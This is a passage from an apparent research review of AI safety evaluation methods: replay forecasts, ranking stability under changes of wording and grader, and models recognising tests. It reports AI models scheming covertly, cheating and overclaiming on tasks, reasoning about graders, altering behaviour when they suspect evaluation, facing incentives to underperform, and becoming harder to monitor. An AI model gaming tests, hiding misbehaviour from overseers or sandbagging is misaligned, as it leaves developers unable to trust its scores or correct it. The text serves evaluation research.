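Drift limits how accurate any forecast can be, and it also makes the measured change in real use less reliable. The study's GPT-5 traffic covers three months and its GPT-5.4 traffic two weeks. If a behavior's rate is 1.3 times higher in March than in the autumn, the cause may be the new model, the season, or a change in the instructions. This is another reason to give little weight to the 14 small changes in the direction count. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

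### How far the results reach

All the evidence comes from one developer's reasoning models in one chat product, and the developer's own staff tested the method. Two of the three sets of forecasts are retrospective. Other developers could repeat the study on their own traffic, and outsiders can replay public conversations, though their forecasts have larger errors.

The releases were also closely related, so the study hardly tested the assumption that people will use a new model much as they used the old one. Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would still work for a new model with very different capabilities.

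A more basic problem is that the same graders, all versions of GPT-5 Thinking with different instructions, labeled both the replays and the real traffic. The study therefore shows how well replay predicts the graders' labels. If a grader misses half of all deceptive replies in both sets, a forecast of half the true rate will look perfect. Comparisons between models can also be wrong. If a grader flags the new model's style more readily than the old one's, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both the replays and the real traffic will show an increase that never happened. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but checking a forecast against the same grader doesn't validate the grader any further.

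### Later system cards

Forecasting is useful as a discipline only if the developer keeps scoring its forecasts, and OpenAI's record since the study is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast rates for the new model but called the method "still experimental". It acknowledged sometimes significant biases, which were visible when GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations. It also warned that the apparent rise in fabricated facts might be an artifact. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before replaying them, which may cause the grader to flag fabrications that aren't there. This may happen more for one model than for the other, in which case the error would not cancel when the two are compared.

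In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly validate the GPT-5.5 forecasts against actual outcomes because it had changed the replay software too much in the meantime. It said it would make such checks a priority for future cards.

OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in its April card, and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in its July card. But harassment was not among the behaviors that differed significantly when OpenAI replayed both models with the new software, so nearly all of the drop must come from changes in the measurement.

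In July OpenAI also stopped comparing forecasts with the old model's real rates and compared two replays instead, to remove errors common to both. The comparison showed a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 30% in misreporting work as complete, among other changes. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. With about 20 behaviors, as in the study, about two changes would meet that standard by chance on average. The card also reports that calculator hacking did not appear at all. The earlier software had reproduced only about one in twenty cases of it, so its absence from a replay is reassuring only if the new software is much better at reproducing it. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, and several of the errors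 for misaligned behavior were too large to be noise.

One forecast in the July card was checked against real use. In a replay of coding conversations from OpenAI staff, seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without asking, were more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use then showed an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed conversations came from staff who were already using a near-final version of the new model, so the replay was not a pure forecast.

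OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a forecast only for this internal coding work. Across 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents the result as an estimate of relative propensity and warns against treating it as a direct measure of safety in outside use.

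## Whether rankings survive a change of wording, software or grader

OpenAI's forecast rate of harassment fell more than sixfold between its April and July 2026 system cards, mostly because OpenAI had changed its measurement method. Testers often reword questions, switch software or replace graders, and any of these changes can shift a model's score. On the comparative view, these shifts do little harm as long as the scores of different models move together and their order stays the same.

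### Sensitivity to wording

Researchers first studied the effect of wording in tests of ability. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues made small changes to prompt layout without changing the questions, and the accuracy of some open models changed by up to 76 percentage points. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so no single layout was fair to all of them. Mizrahi and colleagues then ranked models under many phrasings and found only weak or moderate correlations between the rankings. They recommended averaging each model's score over many phrasings.

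Testing 100 phrasings in full costs 100 times as much as testing one. In 2024 Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, offered a cheaper way, which is to try each phrasing on only a few of the questions and estimate the rest. They model the chance that a language model answers question $j$ correctly under phrasing $i$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is how much the phrasing helps and $\beta_j$ is how hard the question is. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, this gave accurate estimates of the spread of scores over 100 phrasings for the cost of two ordinary runs. The spread is useful in itself. Its low end shows how well a model serves people who phrase things badly, and the model with the better median may do worse there.

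### How much of the sensitivity is crude scoring

Some of the early results were partly an artifact of scoring. Many tests extracted answers with a fixed text pattern or compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options, and both methods can mark a correct answer wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 phrasings each, and had another model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across phrasings under the older scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under that scoring and half a point with a model as judge.

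Rankings became steadier too. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between two phrasings rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a harder science test. Adding three commercial models raised the GPQA Diamond correlation to 0.90, probably because they were far enough ahead to outrank the others under any phrasing. A high rank correlation can therefore arise just because some models in a list are clearly stronger than others.

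This is encouraging for behavioral evaluations, since most already use a model as the grader. But Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to compare against, which a grader deciding whether a reply is sycophantic doesn't have.

### Rewording since 2025

Wording still affects scores, even with better scoring. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 265,000 reworded questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking stayed relatively stable. The models' average scores on the original questions ranged from 24%, the level expected from guessing, to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart for rewording to change their order.

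*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 model scored 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but solved only 38.2% of them under every wording tried. The second figure can be low even if the model rarely fails on any one wording. A model that got each of 20 wordings right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

Rewording affected strong and weak models differently, which matters more for comparisons. Whenever a model originally scored above 60%, it lost more correct answers than it gained. Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, gained about four times as many as it lost on a set of hard math problems. This is partly because a model that scores 93% has few wrong answers left to correct. Still, this kind of rewording will usually narrow the measured gap between a strong model and a weak one without reversing it.

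*PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse what they remember about their users. One measure is how often a model brings a memory into a conversation where it doesn't belong. The researchers reworded 50 test cases and ran them again.

| Model | Failures, original wording | Failures, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 36% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 64% |

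Claude stayed at least 30 points better than the other two. Gemini and Llama swapped places, but their original gap was only two points, or one test case out of 50, which was too small to show which of them was worse.

In *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' writing is, rankings under different wordings agreed more than expected by chance in most comparisons. Few pairs of wordings met the researchers' standard of a 0.9 rank correlation, though noise may be partly to blame, since each model gave ten responses per wording. Average scores also changed with the wording. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 on a ten-point scale under the original wording and as much as 7.97 under another.

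Wording can also affect one model but not another. On OpenAI's questions about missing charts, a strict answer format raised GPT-5.2 Thinking's failure rate but not GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.2's rate was 1.6 times GPT-5.1's in the lenient format and 2.6 times in the strict one.

### How often setups reverse a comparison

*SafetyRepro* is the most systematic test of whether such changes reverse comparisons on alignment benchmarks. Li and colleagues ran three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on XSTest, TruthfulQA (truthfulness), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), and ToxiGen (recognition of implicit hate speech). They combined four versions of the instructions, three levels of randomness in the model's output, three different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, and two scoring methods. Some combinations are impossible, which left 48 setups on four of the benchmarks and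 12 on CrowS-Pairs, or 612 results across the three models.

For a pair of models, let $N_+$ be the number of setups in which the first scores higher, $N_-$ the number in which the second does, and $|C|$ the number of setups in all. The reversal rate is

$$\frac{\min(N_+,N_-)}{|C|}.$$

Suppose model A outscores model B in seven of 12 setups, B outscores A in three, and they tie in two. B's three wins give a reversal rate of 3/12, or 25%. The rate is zero if no two setups put the models in opposite orders, and it can't exceed 50%. A win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by 20 points.

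| Benchmark | Setups | Reversal rate of the least stable pair | Orders of the three models seen, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, the setups split almost evenly between the two possible orders of the least stable pair. XSTest is the only benchmark on which all six possible rankings appeared, but even its least stable pair departed from the more common order in only 14 of 48 setups. A tester could find a setup that produced any particular ranking on XSTest, but one who picked a setup at random would usually get the more common order for any given pair. One of the six rankings also disappears if the setups with the most random output are left out.

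The scoring method also affects rankings. Some setups use a text pattern to extract a label from the model's written answer, while others compare the probabilities of the possible answers. All 12 TruthfulQA setups that used probabilities ranked the models identically, but the text-pattern setups had a reversal rate of up to 36%. On XSTest, the text-pattern setups alone produced all six possible orders.

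Text patterns are one of the methods that Hua and colleagues found unreliable. When Li and colleagues dropped the setups in which the pattern often failed to find a label, all six orders remained. But a pattern can also extract the wrong label, and they leave a manual check for this to future work. It is unknown how many of the reversals would remain with a good grader model.

They also ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages measured different things under the same name. For example, one compared the probabilities of whole answers, and another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Chouldechova and colleagues object to this kind of mismatch, and it is a good reason not to compare one laboratory's published score with another's. But only one model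 went through all three packages, so the experiment can't show whether a ranking would have changed.

The three models are close in size, and models of similar ability are the hardest to rank, so reversals should be rarer among more varied models. Li and colleagues also used a single set of about 300 questions for each benchmark. When they repeated four of the TruthfulQA setups on random samples of 80% of the questions, the order held, although samples that large overlap heavily. Running the models at higher numerical precision preserved the order in 17 of 18 comparisons. The instability seems to come more from wording and scoring than from small technical details.

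### Changing the model that conducts the test

In automated tests such as Bloom, the choice of the model that plays the user can also affect the result. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the user in scenarios that Claude Opus 4.1 had written. Some of the models under test had been instructed to show an odd trait, such as growing peppier as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 played the user, the peppy model scored only about one point higher than its unaltered version on Bloom's ten-point scale. When the other models played the user, the difference was about six points.

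Bloom's success in separating nine of ten altered models from their unaltered versions therefore depended partly on Opus 4.1 being good at conducting the tests. A test may find no difference between two models because the model conducting it was bad at drawing out the behavior.

Bloom ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias in the same order as Anthropic's system card. The two sources reported different quantities, so their agreement is some evidence that rankings are more robust than absolute levels. But Gupta and colleagues had given Bloom example conversations modeled on the system card's test, so the two tests were more alike than independent tests would be.

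They then varied Bloom's settings and used Kendall's W to measure how well the resulting rankings agreed. W is 1 if every setting produces the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings don't agree overall. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of example conversations, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much the testing model reasoned. They describe the ranking as mostly robust to the first two changes.

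That description overstates the agreement. Bloom ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the least biased model in nearly every setting, but the settings hardly agreed on the order of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5's consistent placing could alone produce most of the agreement. If one of four models always came last and the other three fell in random order, W would average about 0.7.

Absolute levels of measured bias also changed. Adding one example conversation raised them for all four models, and allowing more than one turn tended to lower them, because a model could then take back a biased first answer.

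### When the test changes between releases

OpenAI keeps changing its disallowed-content evaluations and rerunning earlier models on the latest version, so two system cards sometimes give different scores for the same pair of models. The table compares the failure rates of GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking in OpenAI's December 2025 card with those in its April 2026 card.

| Type of content | December 2025, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | April 2026, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 |
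|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 25.1% to 14.1% | 29.4% to 19.0% |
| Hate | 17.6% to 7.7% | 19.2% to 7.3% |
| Violence | 7.0% to 4.7% | 20.0% to 12.3% |
| Sexual content | 7.3% to 6.0% | 6.7% to 6.0% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.5% to 3.0% | 8.4% to 5.2% |
| Self-harm | 6.3% to 3.7% | 7.4% to 3.9% |

GPT-5.2 does better in every row in both cards. The failure rates for violence nearly tripled between the two cards, but the improvement from one model to the next only rose from about 33% to 38%. The comparative view predicts this pattern, regardless of what changed between the cards.

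A repeatable result can still fail to match what happens in real use. Both cards show GPT-5.2 producing slightly less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 produced two-thirds more in production traffic.

Smaller differences are less dependable. OpenAI's October and November cards both include results for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant. Nine categories have the same name in both cards, and in seven of them the October version does better both times. The very large improvement on mental health is nearly the same in both. But in one self-harm test, failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% in the first card and stayed at 10.7% in the second. For extremism, failures rose slightly from 6.7% to 7.5% in the first card but fell from 7.8% to 2.2% in the second.

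A deliberate change to the scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. HealthBench scores answers to health questions against a list of criteria, and long answers tend to meet more of them. In April 2026 OpenAI began to correct for this by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so the correction lowered its score by 13.3 points, from 64.2 to 50.9. GPT-5.2's answers averaged 2,645 characters, so the correction lowered its score by only 3.9 points, from 60.7 to 56.8. Which model is better depends on whether the extra length helps the reader, and rerunning the test can't show that.

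The same card contains scores from a new implementation of HealthBench. Before any correction for length, GPT-5.4 scores 55.7, down from the 62.6 OpenAI published in March, while GPT-5.2 fell only from 63.3 to 60.7. The average length of GPT-5.4's answers also fell by almost a third between the two cards, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed, so GPT-5.4 or its settings had probably changed along with the scoring.

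### Grader errors that fall on one model

The April 2026 card contains a likely case of a grader treating two models differently. GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the prompts about hate, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the increase to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. Both models presumably got the same requests, so GPT-5.5 most likely translated more of them and the grader counted those translations as failures. The card gives no corrected rate.

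In December 2025 OpenAI also blamed grader faults for part of GPT-5.2 Instant's decline on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and for failures on a test with images related to self-harm. By late April 2026 it had stopped using two tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, after concluding that much of GPT-5.4's apparent decline may have come from mismatched graders.

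These explanations may all be right, but each investigation began with a score that looked bad. If a developer looks for grader errors only when the new model seems worse, it will miss errors that make the new model look better, and its published comparisons will tend to overstate improvement. OpenAI has occasionally discounted an improvement, though. For example, it noted that one of gpt-5-thinking's gains over o3 was not statistically significant.

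Readers who compare numbers across system cards cannot assume that the test stayed the same. On the missing-chart test, OpenAI reported a deception rate of 9% for gpt-5-thinking in August 2025 and about 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking in December. In August it counted responses that it classified as deceptive, but in December it described the measure as whether the model attempted an answer at all. The difference in rates could come from the models, the definition, or both.

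Even the scores in a single announcement can change after publication. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lowered the published hallucination rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4% after releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, and later restored the original figure. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

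### When the order holds

A change of setup is more likely to reverse the order of two models when the average gap between their scores is small or when the gap varies a lot from setup to setup. Suppose the gap averages $G$ points across setups and is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The probability that a randomly chosen setup reverses the order is then $\Phi(-G/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If $s$ is 5 points, the order reverses in about 2% of setups when the average gap is 10 points and in about 34% when it is 2 points.

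Using many wordings makes small gaps more trustworthy. If the tester averages over 25 wordings whose effects are independent, $s$ falls from 5 points to 1, and the 2-point gap reverses only about 2% of the time. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from one wording to the next. If the same grader scores every response and is harsher on one of the models, averaging over 25 wordings leaves that bias unchanged.

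Using the same settings for both models removes accidental differences, such as in answer format or reasoning level, but not a grader's bias against one of them. To catch that bias, someone has to read a sample of both models' responses, including some that the grader passed, whether the new model looks better or worse.

Customers who compare models from different developers rarely have scores produced under the same settings. Li and colleagues propose that testers publish a standard record of their settings with each score. They acknowledge that a tester could still choose settings that favor a particular model and report them accurately. Scores from several reasonable setups would be harder to manipulate, and if two models ranked differently across setups, the tester could report them as tied.

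## Models that behave differently when they recognize a test

Even when a developer tests two models with the same wording, software and grader, a difference in how well they recognize tests can distort the comparison.

### When awareness cancels out

Suppose a model never suspects a test in real use. During a test it suspects one in a share $\alpha$ of cases, and suspicion cuts its rate of bad behavior by a fraction $g$. If its deployment rate is $d$, its test rate is

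$$t = d\,(1-\alpha g).$$

If $\alpha g$ is the same for the old model and the new one, the bracket cancels out of the ratio, so the test measures the relative change correctly even though it understates both rates. If $\alpha g$ grows between versions, the test exaggerates the improvement or shows one that didn't happen. In the earlier example of two versions that each misbehave in 10% of real cases, $g$ was 0.8 and $\alpha$ grew from 10% to 60%, which lowered the test rate from 9.2% to 5.2%. If $\alpha$ had been 60% for both versions, both would have scored 5.2%, and the developer would have correctly concluded that nothing had changed.

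Suspicion could also make a model behave worse, in which case $g$ is negative. If suspicion doubled the rate of bad behavior, the same growth in awareness would raise the test rate from 11% to 16%, which could hide a real improvement.

The formula also limits how far awareness can lower the measured rate of bad behavior. If suspicion never makes behavior worse, it can at most eliminate bad behavior in the cases where it arises, so the test understates the deployment rate by a factor of at most $1/(1-\alpha)$. That factor is 1.25 if the model suspects a test in 20% of cases, 2.5 at 60%, and 25 at 96%. This assumes that, without suspicion, the model would behave equally badly in the cases where it suspects a test and in the rest. Using the limit requires knowing $\alpha$, which is hard to measure.

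### Three ways to measure awareness

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. To measure detection when asked, they had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classify it as real traffic or a test. To measure voiced awareness, they used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the work. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test.

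| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Voiced awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
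| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

Asking a model whether it is being tested shows what it can work out when prompted, but it may not have made that inference during the task. The detector relied largely on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. This measure also cannot track growth in awareness from GPT-5.2 onward, because it is already close to 100% on every traditional test.

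The other two measures give different results for which tests are easiest to recognize. GPT-5.2 voiced awareness over 20 times as often in the scheming tests as in the cheating tests, but metagamed more in the cheating tests. The monitor for voiced awareness covered only talk of alignment tests, so the zeros for tests of ability are unsurprising.

Both measures depend on what the model writes and on whether the monitor interprets it correctly. A March 2026 OpenAI study tracked metagaming through part of o3's training, before any safety training. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was grading or overseeing it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, and a monitor that searched for mentions of tests could easily miss them.

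Voiced awareness can also vary when recognition doesn't. In one scenario in that study, researchers told the model it was being evaluated. In one version, a high score would block its release, and in the other, a low score would. Several measures of awareness rose during training, but only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to underperform. The model had the same information about being tested in both versions, so the measures must partly reflect how much the test mattered to its decision.

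### Changing awareness to see whether behavior changes

The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects behavior comes from experiments that change that awareness directly. In their 2025 study of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers didn't intend), OpenAI and Apollo Research put o3 in scenarios where it could break a rule and hide it. The model's reasoning sometimes included remarks that the scenario looked like a test of alignment. According to Hobbhahn, removing these remarks made covert behavior more common, and adding them made it less common. The scenario and the model stayed the same, so differences between scenarios can't explain the effect. But the edits can have side effects, since a remark about being tested may also remind the model of its rules, and removing the remark removes that reminder.

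Anthropic intervened on the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of its text. When researchers suppressed signals associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more in some tests. This method can affect test awareness that the model never puts into words. But suppressing any internal signal may disturb a model, so the result is convincing only to the extent that suppressing unrelated signals increases misbehavior less.

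A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, tried this on two Anthropic models with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. In one condition, the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it | Reduction |
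|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 79% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less often than its predecessor, by a factor of about 1.7 without the sentence and 7.6 with it. The apparent size of the improvement therefore depends on how obvious the test is, even though both models got identical prompts. In the formula, $g$ seems to have grown from almost zero to about 0.8 between versions. The true value for Fable 5.2 may be higher, because the model may have treated some runs without the sentence as tests.

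These experiments took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added sentence was tried on only one task, chosen because earlier testing suggested it would be the most informative. Still, a broader comparison supports the same conclusion. On a benchmark of tasks with planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. On an ordinary coding task whose scoring happened to have flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, the benchmark's ranking of the two models is a poor guide to their honesty elsewhere.

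### The correlation in GPT-5

Most published evidence is weaker than this, because it only records whether models behave better in responses that show awareness of the test. Apollo's first analysis of GPT-5, in OpenAI's system card, found that the model acted covertly less often when it voiced awareness of being tested. Apollo took this as a sign that GPT-5 behaved well because it had recognized the test, but later withdrew that reading in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

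In the new analysis, Apollo found no significant relation between GPT-5's awareness of an alignment test and its covert actions within most of the more than 20 test environments. Across all environments, GPT-5 showed awareness in 14.4% of samples but in only 7.2% of those with covert actions, so aware samples contained covert actions half as often as samples in general. This overall difference is hard to interpret because the environments differed greatly in how often the model voiced awareness.

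Pooling results from different environments can make recognizing a test appear to reduce misbehavior when it has no effect. Suppose a model recognizes the test 40% of the time and misbehaves 1% of the time in one environment, but recognizes the test 5% of the time and misbehaves 10% of the time in another. Recognition doesn't affect misbehavior in either environment. If a tester pools 100 responses from each, the misbehavior rate is 2% among responses where the model recognized the test and 6.5% among the rest.

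One environment, an impossible coding task, contributed a lot to the original result. GPT-5 rarely voiced awareness of being tested there, and Apollo counted 57% of its responses as covert. Under a stricter definition, the figure was 2.1%. A similar grading problem affected OpenAI's own coding test. Here it made GPT-5 look as if it was gaming the test when it may not have been.

The reanalysis removes a reason to believe that GPT-5 gamed the tests, but it doesn't show that awareness had no effect. In one environment, covert action was more common when the model voiced awareness. Apollo attributes this to GPT-5 reasoning much more deeply about the ethical conflict when it goes on to break the rule, which gives it more occasion to mention a test. That tendency could mask a real reduction in misbehavior caused by awareness, leaving no correlation between the two. Apollo therefore wanted to run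 experiments that insert or suppress awareness.

Test awareness also probably doesn't account for all of GPT-5's improvement over o3, unless GPT-5 recognized tests far more often than it said. Covert actions fell from 5.12% to 2.46%, a factor of 2.1. If GPT-5 suspected a test only in the 14.4% of samples where it voiced alignment-test awareness, suspicion could explain a factor of at most 1.17, even if it never affected o3. Apollo also measured a broader kind of awareness, which included any reasoning about what the environment rewards, and found it in 48% of samples. That figure raises the limit to 1.9, nearly the whole improvement. But this broader awareness was more common in samples with covert actions, at 72%, which would be surprising if it were preventing them.

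### Tests that make a model look worse

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how models acting as agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a multi-step task. All six models made the right choice less often in tests than in comparable situations in production. This is the opposite of the pattern that discussions of awareness usually assume, in which a model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

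Their explanation is that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. A model may mistake a restriction for part of a puzzle and assume the testers want to see whether it can get past it. The gap between tests and production was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. In an experiment, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the correct purpose and fell substantially when it was told an incorrect one.

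OpenAI's metagaming study describes the same possibility. A model may correctly recognize an alignment test in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. It then misbehaves partly to give the researchers what they seem to want. Such a test overstates how often the model would follow the instruction in real use, at least if nothing there encourages the same mistake.

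Part of the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found may arise because test situations can be harder than real ones, even when researchers try to match them. Six models are also a small sample for relating the size of the gap to mistaken ideas about the test. The experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only the stated purpose. It also helps to explain peralice's result. Fable 5.2 cheated less when given a sentence describing the benchmark as a measure of behavior, which is a strong hint about its purpose.

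So the bias can go in either direction. A model that correctly guesses that a test is about honesty will probably look more honest than it is, and one that mistakes it for a test of resourcefulness may look less honest. Awareness can therefore distort a comparison even if the two models recognize tests equally often. If the new model is simply better at guessing what testers want, its score will improve.

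More awareness doesn't always change behavior. OpenAI ran an alignment test that wasn't used in training on versions of o3 from successive points in its training. In the test, the model has to give a safety board a copy of private answers it has already submitted, and OpenAI checked whether it changed them. The model's reasoning about oversight increased steadily over training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

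### Awareness in late 2026

In published figures, test awareness has risen between some successive models and fallen between others. Anthropic measures it in part by examining a model's internal activity during its automated audit. An investigator model with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far test awareness shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the shares of transcripts in which the judge connected awareness to a concrete choice.

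| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

This measure is more useful for a comparison than voiced awareness, because it leaves out awareness that made no difference. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The measure rose by 8 percentage points from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. If awareness prevented misbehavior in one in ten of the transcripts where it shaped a choice, that increase would lower the measured misbehavior rate by 0.8 points. A change of that size would matter little for a behavior that appears in 30% of transcripts, but it would decide the comparison for one that appears in 1%.

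Voiced awareness has recently fallen in OpenAI's models. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. If suspicion makes these models behave better and the new model suspects tests less often, an improvement in its scores would probably understate the real improvement. But the new model may only mention its suspicions less often. OpenAI faced the same ambiguity with o3 in a scenario about falsifying logs. Between the end of the training stage it studied and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI was still working out how to tell whether later training had taught o3 to act well for good reasons or to keep quiet about the grader.

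That distinction is getting harder to draw. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the models best able to control what they write in their reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

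UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest recent figure. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have dismissed the possibility in many of those cases, but such a test still has almost no responses without that suspicion to compare against. Future models can hardly suspect such a test more often, so any further distortion in comparisons between versions would have to come from a change in how they respond to the suspicion.

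Test awareness has already made one improvement hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in tests run after a security incident, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Either would lower the score, so running the same tests again can't show which explanation is right.

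Rankings of models from different developers are probably even more vulnerable to this problem, because their training has less in common. The Singapore lab Neo Research reports that several leading Chinese models detect safety tests and adjust their behavior, with Kimi K2.6 scoring 60% for evaluation awareness (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). A customer comparing such a model with one that detects tests less often would need to know how much of the difference in their safety scores comes from test detection.

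### Making tests more realistic

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. Replaying real conversations does this well for chat, as the GPT-5.2 figures show. Replaying is harder with agents, which may use hundreds of tools in one task and change files or send requests. A developer can't let an unreleased model act on live systems to see whether it does damage, so the test has to simulate the tools.

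Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play the part of the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff. To make its answers realistic, they gave it four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same request;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier requests and the responses to them;
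- read-only access to network services.

They then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a strong result for GPT-5.4, but a later model may detect things that GPT-5.4 doesn't. The researchers also refined the simulator over eight rounds against their own detector, so it may be fitted to that particular detector, even though they strengthened the detector along the way. They also chose sessions for which they had the complete code. A simulator has less to copy when the new model takes a very different route from the old one.

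Scenarios invented to tempt a model are harder to pass off as real use than ordinary tasks are. Anthropic's more realistic scenarios removed only about half of its models' awareness of being tested, and most of the models misbehaved about as often as before. Awareness may have had little effect on those models. Or the changes may have removed the easy cues but left the suspicious plot, so the models still recognized the cases that mattered most. Igor Ivanov, who designs tests for scheming, however, reports making some that were indistinguishable from production data.

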